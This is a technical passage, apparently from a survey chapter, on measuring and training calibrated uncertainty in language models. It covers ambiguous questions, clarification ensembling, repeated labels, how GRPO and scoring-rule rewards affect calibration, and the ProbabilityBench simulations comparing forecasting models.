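Goloburda and colleagues avoided such counts in *Why Don't You Know?* by having a language model judge each reply right or wrong. Their dataset has 539 triplets, each with one question that has a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that lacks the context needed to answer it. In an example from their instructions for writing the questions, the clear version asks which football club was first to win three named European tournaments, while the version with missing context refers only to "all three of those tournaments".

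They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), shows how well a score picks out wrong replies. To compute it, they discard the most uncertain replies first and track the accuracy of the rest. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than discarding at random, and 1 means it rates every wrong reply as more uncertain than every right one. The table gives averages over the five models.

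| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with missing context | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole reply | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

The average PRR of all 16 scores fell whenever Goloburda and colleagues added either kind of ambiguous question, but the two kinds affect the scores in opposite ways.

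When a question has several right answers, uncertainty scores are too high because they count the spread across correct answers as possible error. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives each of four correct answers a probability of 0.25, the score based on the reply's probability is −ln 0.25 = 1.39, whichever animal it names. A model that gives the only correct answer to another question a probability of 0.25 gets the same score, although it will probably be wrong.

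Missing context makes the uncertainty scores too low. The models consistently answered one interpretation of the question, so their replies looked more certain than wrong replies to clear questions. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time. The prompt's instruction to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer probably contributed to this. But a useful score would still have been high for these replies, whether or not the models were free to ask.

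The drop for confidence stated in words is harder to explain. Goloburda and colleagues showed each model its own reply and asked for the probability that it was correct. For "camel", that probability should still be close to 1, so this score doesn't have to fail mathematically, yet it dropped the most. The size of the drop also varies greatly between models. With several right answers, the PRR fell from 0.764 to 0.076 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.437 to 0.338 for Gemma-3-12B. Part of the drop may come from the grading. The judge marked a reply wrong if it wasn't on the list of accepted answers, so a valid answer missing from the list would count as a confident error.

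As in Tomov and colleagues' tests, the smaller models were sometimes exceptions. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, several scores were slightly more useful with several right answers than with one. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned only one of the answers and repeat it. They also ran a smaller test on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using the five scores that don't require token probabilities. The PRR again fell for every score, although for GPT-5.4's stated confidence it fell fairly little, from 0.625 with one right answer to 0.542 with all three types.

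One earlier result seems to conflict with these findings. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues, who published the original MAQA questions in 2025, found entropy and agreement between replies to be robust even when a question has several right answers. The form of the question probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues asked for all the right answers in one reply, so only the complete list is correct and variation between replies is again a sign of ignorance.

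### Comparing answers to clarified questions

The proof rules out only methods that rely on a single prediction. One way to get more information is to change the input and see how the prediction changes. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the input. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" means the US.
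2. The model under test answers each clarified version several times, which gives a distribution of answers for each.
3. The average of these distributions serves as the overall prediction, and its entropy as the total uncertainty.
4. The total splits into the average entropy within each clarified version and a remainder, which is the mutual information between the clarification and the answer.

The remainder is large when different clarifications lead to different answers, so it measures the ambiguity of the input. The entropy within each version remains after clarification, so Hou and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the model's ignorance. Suppose a customer's message has two readings, to which the clarifying model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Here are three models that all give "refund" an overall probability of 0.6:

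| Probability of "refund" under the first reading | Under the second reading | Entropy from ambiguity | Entropy from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.309 | 0.364 |

Hou and colleagues used the ambiguity term to identify the ambiguous questions among 200 from AmbigQA, the dataset behind AmbigQA*, with GPT-3.5 giving the answers. The AUROC, which is the chance that an ambiguous question gets a higher value than an unambiguous one, was 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with about 0.55 for methods that don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It rose to 0.898 with the dataset's own clarifications. The main weakness is therefore in step 1. Ambiguities in AmbigQA are often subtle, and a model can't write clarifications for those it fails to detect.

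The method also assumes that all aleatoric uncertainty comes from unclear input, as Hou and colleagues state. Clarifying a question about a fair coin doesn't change the chance of heads, so a model that correctly gives 0.5 under every rewording would have an ambiguity term of 0 and an ignorance term of 0.693, and would look completely ignorant. The same problem arises when readers understand a text the same way but judge it differently. The 0.6 and 0.4 in the example are how often the clarifying model proposes each reading, which may not match how often customers mean it.

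Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?* that a model's ignorance can also hide a question's ambiguity. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the later film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, so the entropy of its answers is zero even though the question is ambiguous.

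CircleClar, a method from Tang and colleagues, estimates which of an ambiguous question's right answers a particular model knows. It prompts the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each one, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer, then answers the clarified question repeatedly. The method keeps an answer if the model gives it again often enough. The model should abstain if no answer is kept, give the answer if one is, and ask which meaning was intended if several are.

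CircleClar recovered the right set of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage shrank with larger models, which did well when Tang and colleagues asked them once for all the answers. The method can't detect a mistake that a model makes consistently, because the model will return to the same wrong answer. It also counts the surviving answers without estimating how likely each one is, so it could show that the double-charge message has two readings but couldn't provide the 0.6.

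### Getting two labels for the same input

Repeated labels offer a way to separate ambiguity from ignorance without rewriting anything. Take the 1,000 messages that all get 0.6, and ask two random readers about each. If p* is 0.6 for every message, both readers answer "refund" 36% of the time, and they disagree 48% of the time. If p* is 1 for 600 messages and 0 for the rest, both answer "refund" 60% of the time, and they never disagree. For a calibrated model,

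P(both labels are "refund") = E[p*²] = q² + Var(p*)

where the average and the variance are over all inputs that get the probability q. The variance is 0 in the first case and 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 in the second. It is the grouping loss for the Brier score, the part of the error that recalibration can't remove, and two labels per input are enough to estimate it.

A model can also learn to predict both readers' labels together. Its prediction for the pair implies how the first reader's answer should change its prediction for the second. If the model understands the double-charge message, one reader's "refund" gives it no new information about the next reader, so the probability stays at 0.6. If it doesn't know the word "reimburse", the first reader's answer reveals what the message means, and the probability for the second reader should rise to nearly 1. Johnson and colleagues developed this idea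 in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024).

Sampling two replies from an ordinary model doesn't have the same effect. The replies are independent draws from one distribution, so both will be "refund" with probability q² whether or not the model is ignorant. Yadkori and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem by putting a possible answer in the prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes. Their method, in the third row of the table of results for MAQA* and AmbigQA*, did little better than semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues attribute its failure to unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading information in a prompt.

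Higher-order calibration, which Ahdritz and colleagues studied in 2024, extends the idea from pairs to the whole distribution of p*. The model predicts how p* is distributed among the inputs it can't tell apart. For messages like the double-charge one, it might predict that about 60 of 100 readers will answer "refund" for each message. For messages containing a word it hasn't learned, it might predict that all readers will answer "refund" for 60% of the messages and none will for the other 40%. The model is higher-order calibrated if these predictions match the true distribution of p* within each group of inputs.

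Nobody observes p* in practice, so Ahdritz and colleagues also consider a version in which the model must match the distribution of the shares observed with k labels per input. With few labels, this distribution differs from that of p*. Suppose p* is 0.6 for every input in a group. Two labels per input produce shares of 0, 0.5 and 1, so a model that matches the observed shares perfectly will predict values that never occur as true probabilities. The table shows how far the observed share is from 0.6 on average.

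| Labels per input | Average distance from the true share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

Dai and colleagues measured this gap in their simulated peer-review and credit-risk cases. With few labels per input, predictors could closely match the distribution of observed shares and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. Nearly all of the remaining error came from the difference between these two distributions, which shrank as the number of labels grew.

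Two labels per input are still enough to determine the mean and variance of p* within a group, but not the full shape of its distribution. The formula above corrects for the sampling noise. The error arises when someone reads the observed shares as true probabilities.

The variance describes a group of inputs, so it can show that many of the messages at 0.6 are clear ones that the model fails to understand, but not which ones. It also can't be estimated for events that produce only one label, such as whether a customer cancels within the month.

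### Adding an ambiguity signal

If an ambiguity detector exists, its output can help interpret an uncertainty score. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one small network to estimate the probability â that a question is ambiguous, and two others to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. The final error score is

(1 − â) × (score for clear questions) + â × (score for ambiguous questions)

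The combined model can then treat high entropy as a warning on clear questions and give it less weight on ambiguous ones.

Detecting ambiguity is the hard part. In 2023, Cole and colleagues tried to predict it from a model's outputs, and none of their methods beat chance by a meaningful margin. They had more success with calibration on ambiguous questions, where confidence based on repeated samples did better than the probability of the reply. Staliūnaitė and colleagues' detectors reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA. For Llama-3.1-8B, no single uncertainty score exceeded 0.55, but detectors using only the model's internal states reached 0.71 to 0.73. Those states evidently contain information about ambiguity that the spread of the replies doesn't show.

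For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, the ambiguity signal raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513. When the error predictor already had all six uncertainty scores, the PRR rose only from 0.555 to 0.571. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same questions they report results for, so both figures may be somewhat too high.

Some of the gain may come from something other than knowing which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues repeated the test with yes-or-no ambiguity labels in place of the detector's estimates. Human annotators supplied the labels for AmbigQA, and a language model generated them for TriviaQA. The labels often helped less than the estimates. The difference was clearest for the score based on suggested answers, which predicted errors poorly on TriviaQA. Its PRR there rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the detector's estimates but fell to 0.196 with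 the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that the detector's estimates contain information about errors as well as ambiguity, because the detector has access to other uncertainty scores.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, also detect ambiguity from a model's internal states, before it answers a medical question. They had a language model rewrite clear exam questions by removing clinical details, making the wording vaguer or introducing mild contradictions. A linear classifier could separate the clear questions from the rewritten ones. Requesting clarification when the classifier's score was high improved accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four models. But all the ambiguous questions came from the same rewriting process, so a classifier could do well on this test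 by recognising vague phrasing. It might then miss a precisely worded question that lacks a crucial detail.

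## Does training push probabilities towards 0 and 1?

Some training methods push a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, and others move them towards the true probabilities. If 60% of readers label a message "refund", log loss on labels sampled from those readers is lowest when the model assigns "refund" a probability of 0.6. But a model rewarded whenever its answer matches the sampled label gets the most reward on average by always answering "refund", so this training pushes the probability of "refund" towards 1.

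### The incentives at p* = 0.6

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, then adapt it in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the model's log loss on the labels of a set of inputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward.

Suppose a reply earns 1 if it matches a sampled label and 0 otherwise. If the model replies "refund" to the double-charge message with probability q, its expected reward is

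0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is the linear score again, so the expected reward is highest at q = 1, and the model learns to always give the more likely answer. This maximizes its accuracy, but the probability it assigns to that answer approaches 1 even though the answer is right only 60% of the time.

With two options, q depends on the difference z between their raw scores. Each training step moves z, on average, in proportion to 0.6 − q under log loss and to 0.2q(1 − q) under the reward:

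| Current q | Log loss on sampled labels | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.042 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.048 |
| 0.9 | −0.30 | +0.018 |
| 0.99 | −0.39 | +0.002 |

Log loss pushes the probability towards 0.6 from either side, while the reward keeps pushing it towards 1, though more weakly as it gets close. The reward also depends only on the answer, so if the model writes a confidence next to it, the reward is the same whether that number is 0.6 or anything else.

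A question with several acceptable answers is different, because any mixture of correct replies earns the full reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that puts all its probability on a single correct reply is among the best. The paper also states that every optimal model does this, but a model that names a camel half the time and a scorpion the other half scores just as well on the desert-animal question. In practice, though, models often lose variety. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 diagnoses per patient, drawn from a model trained to give one correct diagnosis, included about four different ones on average. A model trained to list three at a time produced about eight.

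Training with log loss can also push probabilities towards 0 and 1. Training on majority labels moves q towards 1, for the same reason that a temperature fitted to them comes out too low. Sampled labels have a similar effect if the model memorises them. Suppose many messages have p* = 0.6 and one label each, and after many passes the model gives 0.99 to each message's label. Its log loss on those labels is 0.01, compared with 0.67 if it gave 0.6. But a new reader agrees with the memorised label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the expected log loss on new labels is 2.22. Developers can catch this by checking the loss on messages they kept out of training.

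### What happens when models are rewarded for correct answers

OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was better calibrated before post-training than after it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning often worsens calibration. OpenAI tested calibration on a multiple-choice exam with one right answer per question, so the result doesn't show how post-training affected calibration on ambiguous inputs.

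More recent studies examine reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program compares each reply with a known answer. Most use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the double-charge message, this division makes the average push at q = 0.99 about ten times as strong.

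Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems, which are hard but not ambiguous. The model's average confidence in its output rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its ECE still fell from 0.311 to 0.248 on average over five maths benchmarks, because its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

An Amazon study compared the two kinds of post-training directly. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 everyday-knowledge questions or 500 content-moderation decisions. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. Averaged over the three models, their results on the two tasks were:

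| Training | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: ECE | Moderation: accuracy | Moderation: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 75.0% | 22.6% | 79.4% | 19.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.3% | 7.4% | 86.5% | 4.2% |
| GRPO | 79.8% | 18.7% | 88.5% | 11.3% |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 78.4% | 13.1% | 88.9% | 7.6% |

The released models were already overconfident before GRPO and stayed that way after it, although Yaldiz and colleagues write that reinforcement learning produces extremely overconfident models. The gap between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning could come from the training method or from written reasoning, since the GRPO models reason in writing before they decide and the fine-tuned models answer at once.

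Two further experiments suggest that the decision token's probability depends heavily on the reasoning before it. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies per question from the released models, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of the replies. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite decision. The model switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave the decision token a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly the preceding text points to a decision, and is weak evidence of whether that decision is right.

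A reward for correctness doesn't favour well-calibrated replies, because a correct answer earns 1 whatever probability the model gives it. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO can't improve calibration because there are no well-calibrated replies for it to reinforce, but this reward wouldn't favour such replies even if they existed.

Their solution applies GRPO to the reasoning and a separate log loss to the decision token. The target for the log loss is a probability of 1 for the decision if it is correct, and equal probabilities for all options if it is wrong. According to the abstract, this cuts ECE by up to 9 points, and the largest reduction in the results is 8.4 points, from 24.4% to 16.0% for the smallest model on the knowledge questions.

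With two options, these targets also work on ambiguous inputs. Suppose the decision token is "refund" with probability q. Averaged over sampled decisions and labels, the target for "refund" is 0.3 + 0.5q, which equals q only when q is 0.6. With more options, the method spreads probability too evenly. If one of five options is correct with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.4 and the rest never, the average targets match the model's probabilities at about 0.35 and 0.23 for the first two options and 0.14 for each of the others. The experiments don't test this, because every question has a single gold label. Some of the moderation prompts may be ambiguous, but their labels don't show which.

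### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani and colleagues have the model write a confidence q after its answer, and reward both. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p², so the model should also choose the answer with the highest p. The table gives expected rewards for the double-charge message, and shows why the reward needs both parts and why log loss can't simply replace the Brier score.

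| Answer and written confidence | Correctness minus Brier | Minus Brier only | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund", 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| "Refund", 1 | 0.20 | −0.40 | minus infinity |
| "No refund", 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| A nonsense answer, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the last two rewards, the model does best by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and assigning it zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward avoids this when it uses the Brier score, and that a suitably weighted version avoids it with other bounded scoring rules. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives more general conditions for rewards that encourage both accuracy and calibration.

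Even with the combined reward, the model should answer "refund" every time and write a confidence of 0.6. The probability of answering "refund" therefore still approaches 1, and a user who samples 20 replies and counts the answers will find no sign of the ambiguity.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed zero, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions. Training with the correctness reward alone gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Adding the Brier term to the reward reduced ECE to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%. On six other datasets, the untrained model's average ECE was 0.40. It rose to 0.46 after training with the correctness reward alone and fell to 0.21 with the Brier term.

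This test is closer to ambiguity than maths is, because a question with missing paragraphs can have several plausible answers. But each question has only one gold answer, and the 0.03 is an average over complete and incomplete evidence. Damani and colleagues also say that their theory doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Puri and colleagues tested the same reward on medical cases with too little information for a single diagnosis. The ECE of the model's diagnosis was 0.34 with the correctness reward and 0.02 with the Brier term. However, any condition on a list of plausible diagnoses counted as correct. A confidence of 0.8 therefore means an 80% chance that the diagnosis is on the list, which can be much higher than the chance that the patient has the disease.

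They also trained models to write three answers with a confidence for each. On questions with missing paragraphs, the ECE of the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model that wrote one answer. The three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. In principle, the reward should have corrected this, but the models didn't try lower totals often enough during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies the same problem for single answers, where reinforcement learning has few chances to reward a confidence of 60% if the model hardly ever writes it. Adding a supervised stage first, to teach the model a wider range of confidences, improved calibration on 16 standard academic benchmarks, where the usual difficulty is finding one right answer.

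The Brier term can also lower accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, although the average over five benchmarks fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as training goals in an overconfident model, because training that makes correct replies more likely also tends to raise confidence. Their method therefore rewards the reasoning for correctness and the written confidence for calibration, and keeps each reward from affecting the other part of the reply. Its average accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the Brier reward.

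That success on hard questions doesn't carry over to ambiguous ones. The method bases its confidence target partly on the share of correct replies in a group of eight. If five of the eight are right on a hard maths problem, that share is a useful estimate of the model's chance of success. On the double-charge message, a model that always replies "refund" gets all eight right if the sampled label is "refund" and all eight wrong if it isn't, so the target is 1 or 0. Because the reward is based on the absolute distance from that target, the best confidence at p* = 0.6 is 1.

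### Why a proper scoring rule can still go wrong

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed this with 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with a known probability of "yes". A minimal model stated a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and was rewarded with the log score on one sampled answer. After training with GRPO, it stated 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below, giving an ECE of 0.24. Without the division, its ECE was 0.002. Accuracy was 75% both times, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

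The cause is that the rewards in a group vary by different amounts for different labels. Suppose the model's statements for one message vary slightly around 0.6. If the label is "no refund", these small differences change the log score 1.5 times as much as they do if it is "refund". Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that difference and so gives the "no refund" labels too little weight. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that training aims at instead of p*. For two options and statements that vary only slightly around q, their formula reduces to

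target odds = (odds of p*) × (odds of q)

where the odds of a probability are p / (1 − p). At p* = 0.6 and q = 0.6, both odds are 1.5, so the target odds are 2.25, a probability of 0.69. Once the model's statements reach 0.69, the target is 0.77. It stays ahead of the model all the way to 1. The same calculation holds for the Brier score. With more than two options, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between options.

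Both groups also tested this on real outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Ye and colleagues trained a larger model to search the news and forecast events from a prediction market, using the Brier score without the division. The score, summed over all outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on new events. Restoring the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the top forecast was right. These questions are much better evidence about ambiguous inputs than maths problems, because their answers were uncertain given the available information. But each event has only one outcome, so neither test can show whether an individual probability was right.

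A second difficulty is the noise in single outcomes. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to state the probability that the team with the ball would win an American football game. Rewarding the model according to the Brier score of its forecast against the actual result made its calibration worse. They attribute this to the noise and to training's effect on the model's written reasoning, which became incoherent as the final probability changed.

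If a team's true probability of winning, p*, is 0.6, a prediction of 0.9 gets a better Brier score than 0.6 when the team wins, but 0.6 is better by 0.09 on average. In football, all the plays in a game also share the same final result, so thousands of plays contain far fewer independent outcomes.

Singh and colleagues replaced the result with the share of past teams in the same situation that went on to win. If that share is 0.6, stating 0.6 always scores 0.09 better than stating 0.9. They also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by blocking training updates to the reasoning text. With direct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

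Noise doesn't always prevent good calibration, since Bereket and Leskovec achieved it with single outcomes. Singh and colleagues' solution also needs many comparable past cases. Game situations can be grouped by score and time remaining, and a simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score as the trained model. A company rarely receives the same ambiguous message often enough to build such a table. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead collect outcomes on a large scale by waiting for real events to resolve, and they score each forecast with a proper scoring rule.

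### Training on the annotators' shares

When many people have labelled each input, a developer can reward the model for matching their answers directly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, did this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which wrote a probability for every option. The reward for each reply was

H × (1 − D)

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. H is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that it is 0 when the annotators are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. Wu and colleagues intended it to give ambiguous items more influence on training.

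They tested the method on ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 answers per item, so these inputs are ambiguous. They also used two emotion datasets with 5 to 12 annotations per item. The table shows the average distance from the annotators' shares, along with accuracy against the majority label on ChaosNLI.

| Training | ChaosNLI distance | ChaosNLI accuracy | Emotion in speech: distance | Emotion in text: distance |
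|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% | 0.640 | 0.681 |
| Reward based on majority labels | 0.477 | 69.9% | 0.580 | 0.542 |
| Reward based on shares, without H | 0.192 | 73.6% | 0.550 | 0.449 |
| Reward based on shares, with H | 0.181 | 76.8% | 0.544 | 0.465 |

On ChaosNLI, training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from the shares of annotators who chose each label, mainly on ambiguous items. On a measure of overlap with those shares, where 1 is a perfect match, this model scored 0.970 on the least ambiguous items and 0.693 on the most ambiguous ones, where the untrained model scored 0.844. Training on the shares instead improved accuracy and also brought the probabilities closer to the shares.

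The weight H probably isn't responsible for much of this. All replies to one item have the same H, so H multiplies both the differences between their rewards and the standard deviation of those rewards. GRPO divides the differences by the standard deviation, which cancels H. Under Wu and colleagues' formulas, H can matter only when the annotators are unanimous or nearly so. The small difference between the last two rows may just be variation between training runs. On emotion in text, the version without H came closer to the shares.

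The model can also make large errors on individual items even when the average distance is low. In one example, annotators judged the statement that economists had tired of both clever analyses and data collection. In the context, the economists had tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection. Among annotators, 45% called the statement correct, 38% incorrect and 17% neither. The untrained model gave "incorrect" a probability of 1. After training, the model gave "neither" 0.50 and "incorrect" 0.30, although it had written in its reasoning that the probability of "neither" was moderate and that of "incorrect" was high.

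The method also needs many labels per item. If each item had a single sampled label, H would always be 0, so the reward would be 0 for every reply and the model would learn nothing. Removing H from the reward would push the model towards certainty, because at p* = 0.6 the expected distance is smaller for a model that states 1 (0.40) than for one that states 0.6 (0.54). A developer with one label per input should use log loss or the Brier score instead.

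## How close do current models come to the right probability?

Where the right probability is known, current models are often far from it. Dai and colleagues simulated a peer-review task in which they could calculate every paper's exact chance of acceptance. With 50 examples to learn from, Jev closed 43% of the gap between a forecaster that gives every paper the base rate and one that gives each paper its exact chance. GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model from OpenAI, did worse than the base-rate forecaster with the same examples.

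### Hiding facts to create a known amount of ambiguity

The peer-review task is part of *ProbabilityBench*, which Dai and colleagues released in October 2026. The other two tasks are credit risk and covert information transfer. In each task, a program draws the facts of a case at random, decides the outcome by a fixed rule, and writes a memo that leaves out some of the facts. Many different cases can produce the same memo, and their outcomes can differ. The right probability for a memo is therefore

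p* = (total probability of the matching cases with a positive outcome) / (total probability of all matching cases)

One credit-risk memo describes a healthcare company in a shrinking economy, with strong cash flow, moderate debt payments and little access to refinancing. The question is whether the company will default within a year. The memo omits the size of its cash buffer and how soon it must repay the principal on its loans. Under the simulation's rules, the chance of default depends on those two facts, as shown below. The percentages show how common each level is among companies that match the memo.

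| Principal repayments | Limited buffer (45%) | Moderate buffer (27%) | Substantial buffer (28%) | Buffer not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out (48%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately concentrated (27%) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Concentrated in the near term (25%) | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Not stated | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The memo contains neither fact, so p*, the right probability given the information in the memo, is 0.12. It would be 0.48 if the memo included the fact that repayments were concentrated in the near term, and 0.97 if it also included the fact that the cash buffer was limited. Some uncertainty remains even when the memo contains every listed fact, because the rule includes a random adjustment that is not in any memo.

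For peer review, the program scores each paper on eight qualities, such as novelty and technical validity, then adds the random adjustment, which represents everything else that affects a committee's decision. It accepts the paper if the total is at least 11.5, but always rejects papers with a serious flaw in their validity. One of the example papers scores 12.0, so the program rejects it only if the adjustment is below −0.5. That happens 14% of the time, so p* is 0.86.

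If the memo left out this paper's low novelty, p* would rise to 0.93, because just over half of the papers matching the shorter memo are more novel and score higher. Omitting a fact can therefore make the right probability for one case more extreme, even though it adds uncertainty on average.

Dai and colleagues measure the total ambiguity by the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve from the memos alone:

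| Task | All listed facts shown | One fact hidden | Two facts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Credit risk | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

Most of the ambiguity in the last two columns comes from the missing facts. Without the random adjustment, hiding one fact would still give a Bayes error of 7.5% in peer review and 9.9% in credit risk.

### Sixteen models compared

Dai and colleagues tested eight decision models and eight language models that write text. For each of 900 new cases per task, they hid one fact from the memo and asked the models for the probability of a positive outcome. The memos don't state the rules, so every model also received 25 other memos with their outcomes. Each memo includes eight irrelevant details that the models have to learn to ignore, such as the number of figures in a paper.

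GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence from p* in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two tasks. Both are general-purpose language models that reasoned before answering. Four of the other language models had reasoning switched off, so the comparison can't show how much of their advantage came from reasoning.

Perplexity's Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in every task, at $0.02 per million input tokens. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and Terra costs $2, plus $12 per million output tokens. A credit-risk prompt with its 25 examples came to about 4,800 tokens for Terra. At that length, the input for 100,000 cases would cost $960 with Terra, $20 with Jev and a little under $10 with Decider. Sonnet has the same input price per token as Terra, but the same prompts come to 60% more tokens.

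Dai and colleagues plot price against KL divergence and mark the models that no other model beats on both. Decision models took 10 of the 14 marked places across the three tasks. This count slightly overstates how well they did, because the cheapest model is always marked, however poor its probabilities are, and Decider got three places that way. Dai and colleagues also don't claim that the differences between the marked models are statistically significant. More expensive models didn't consistently give better probabilities.

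### Examples helped Jev and hurt Luna

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues gave Jev and Luna between 0 and 50 examples and tested them on 1,500 new cases per task. The KL divergences in peer review were:

| Forecaster | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.199 | 0.411 |
| The base rate, 0.241, for every paper | 0.358 | 0.358 |

The last row follows from the design of the simulation, in which the program accepts 24.1% of papers. Giving every paper a probability of 0.241 has an expected log loss of 0.552, which is 0.358 more than the expected loss of 0.194 from stating p*. Jev's excess loss of 0.203 is 43% smaller than this but still large, about the same as the excess from stating 0.86 for every message whose true probability is 0.6.

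Without examples, Luna was closer to p* than Jev was. With 50 examples, Luna was further from p* than a forecaster that never reads the papers. Having to estimate the base rate from the same 50 examples would add only about 0.01 to that forecaster's KL divergence.

Luna may have done worse because the examples show outcomes instead of probabilities. A paper with a p* of 0.86 appears only as accepted or rejected. A model that fits a rule to all 50 outcomes can treat chance variation as a pattern and make overconfident predictions from it. The effect of examples on Luna also varied a lot between the three random draws of data, so 0.411 is an imprecise estimate.

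The other tasks gave different results. In credit risk, examples improved both models, Jev more than Luna. In covert information transfer, examples made little difference to Jev, and Luna did best without them.

Even an ideal learner couldn't be expected to reach a KL divergence of zero here, because fifty outcomes are too few to work out the rule, which has weights for eight qualities and a threshold of 11.5. The KL divergence therefore reflects both what a model hasn't learned about the invented world and any failure to express the uncertainty it should have, and a high value doesn't show which is responsible.

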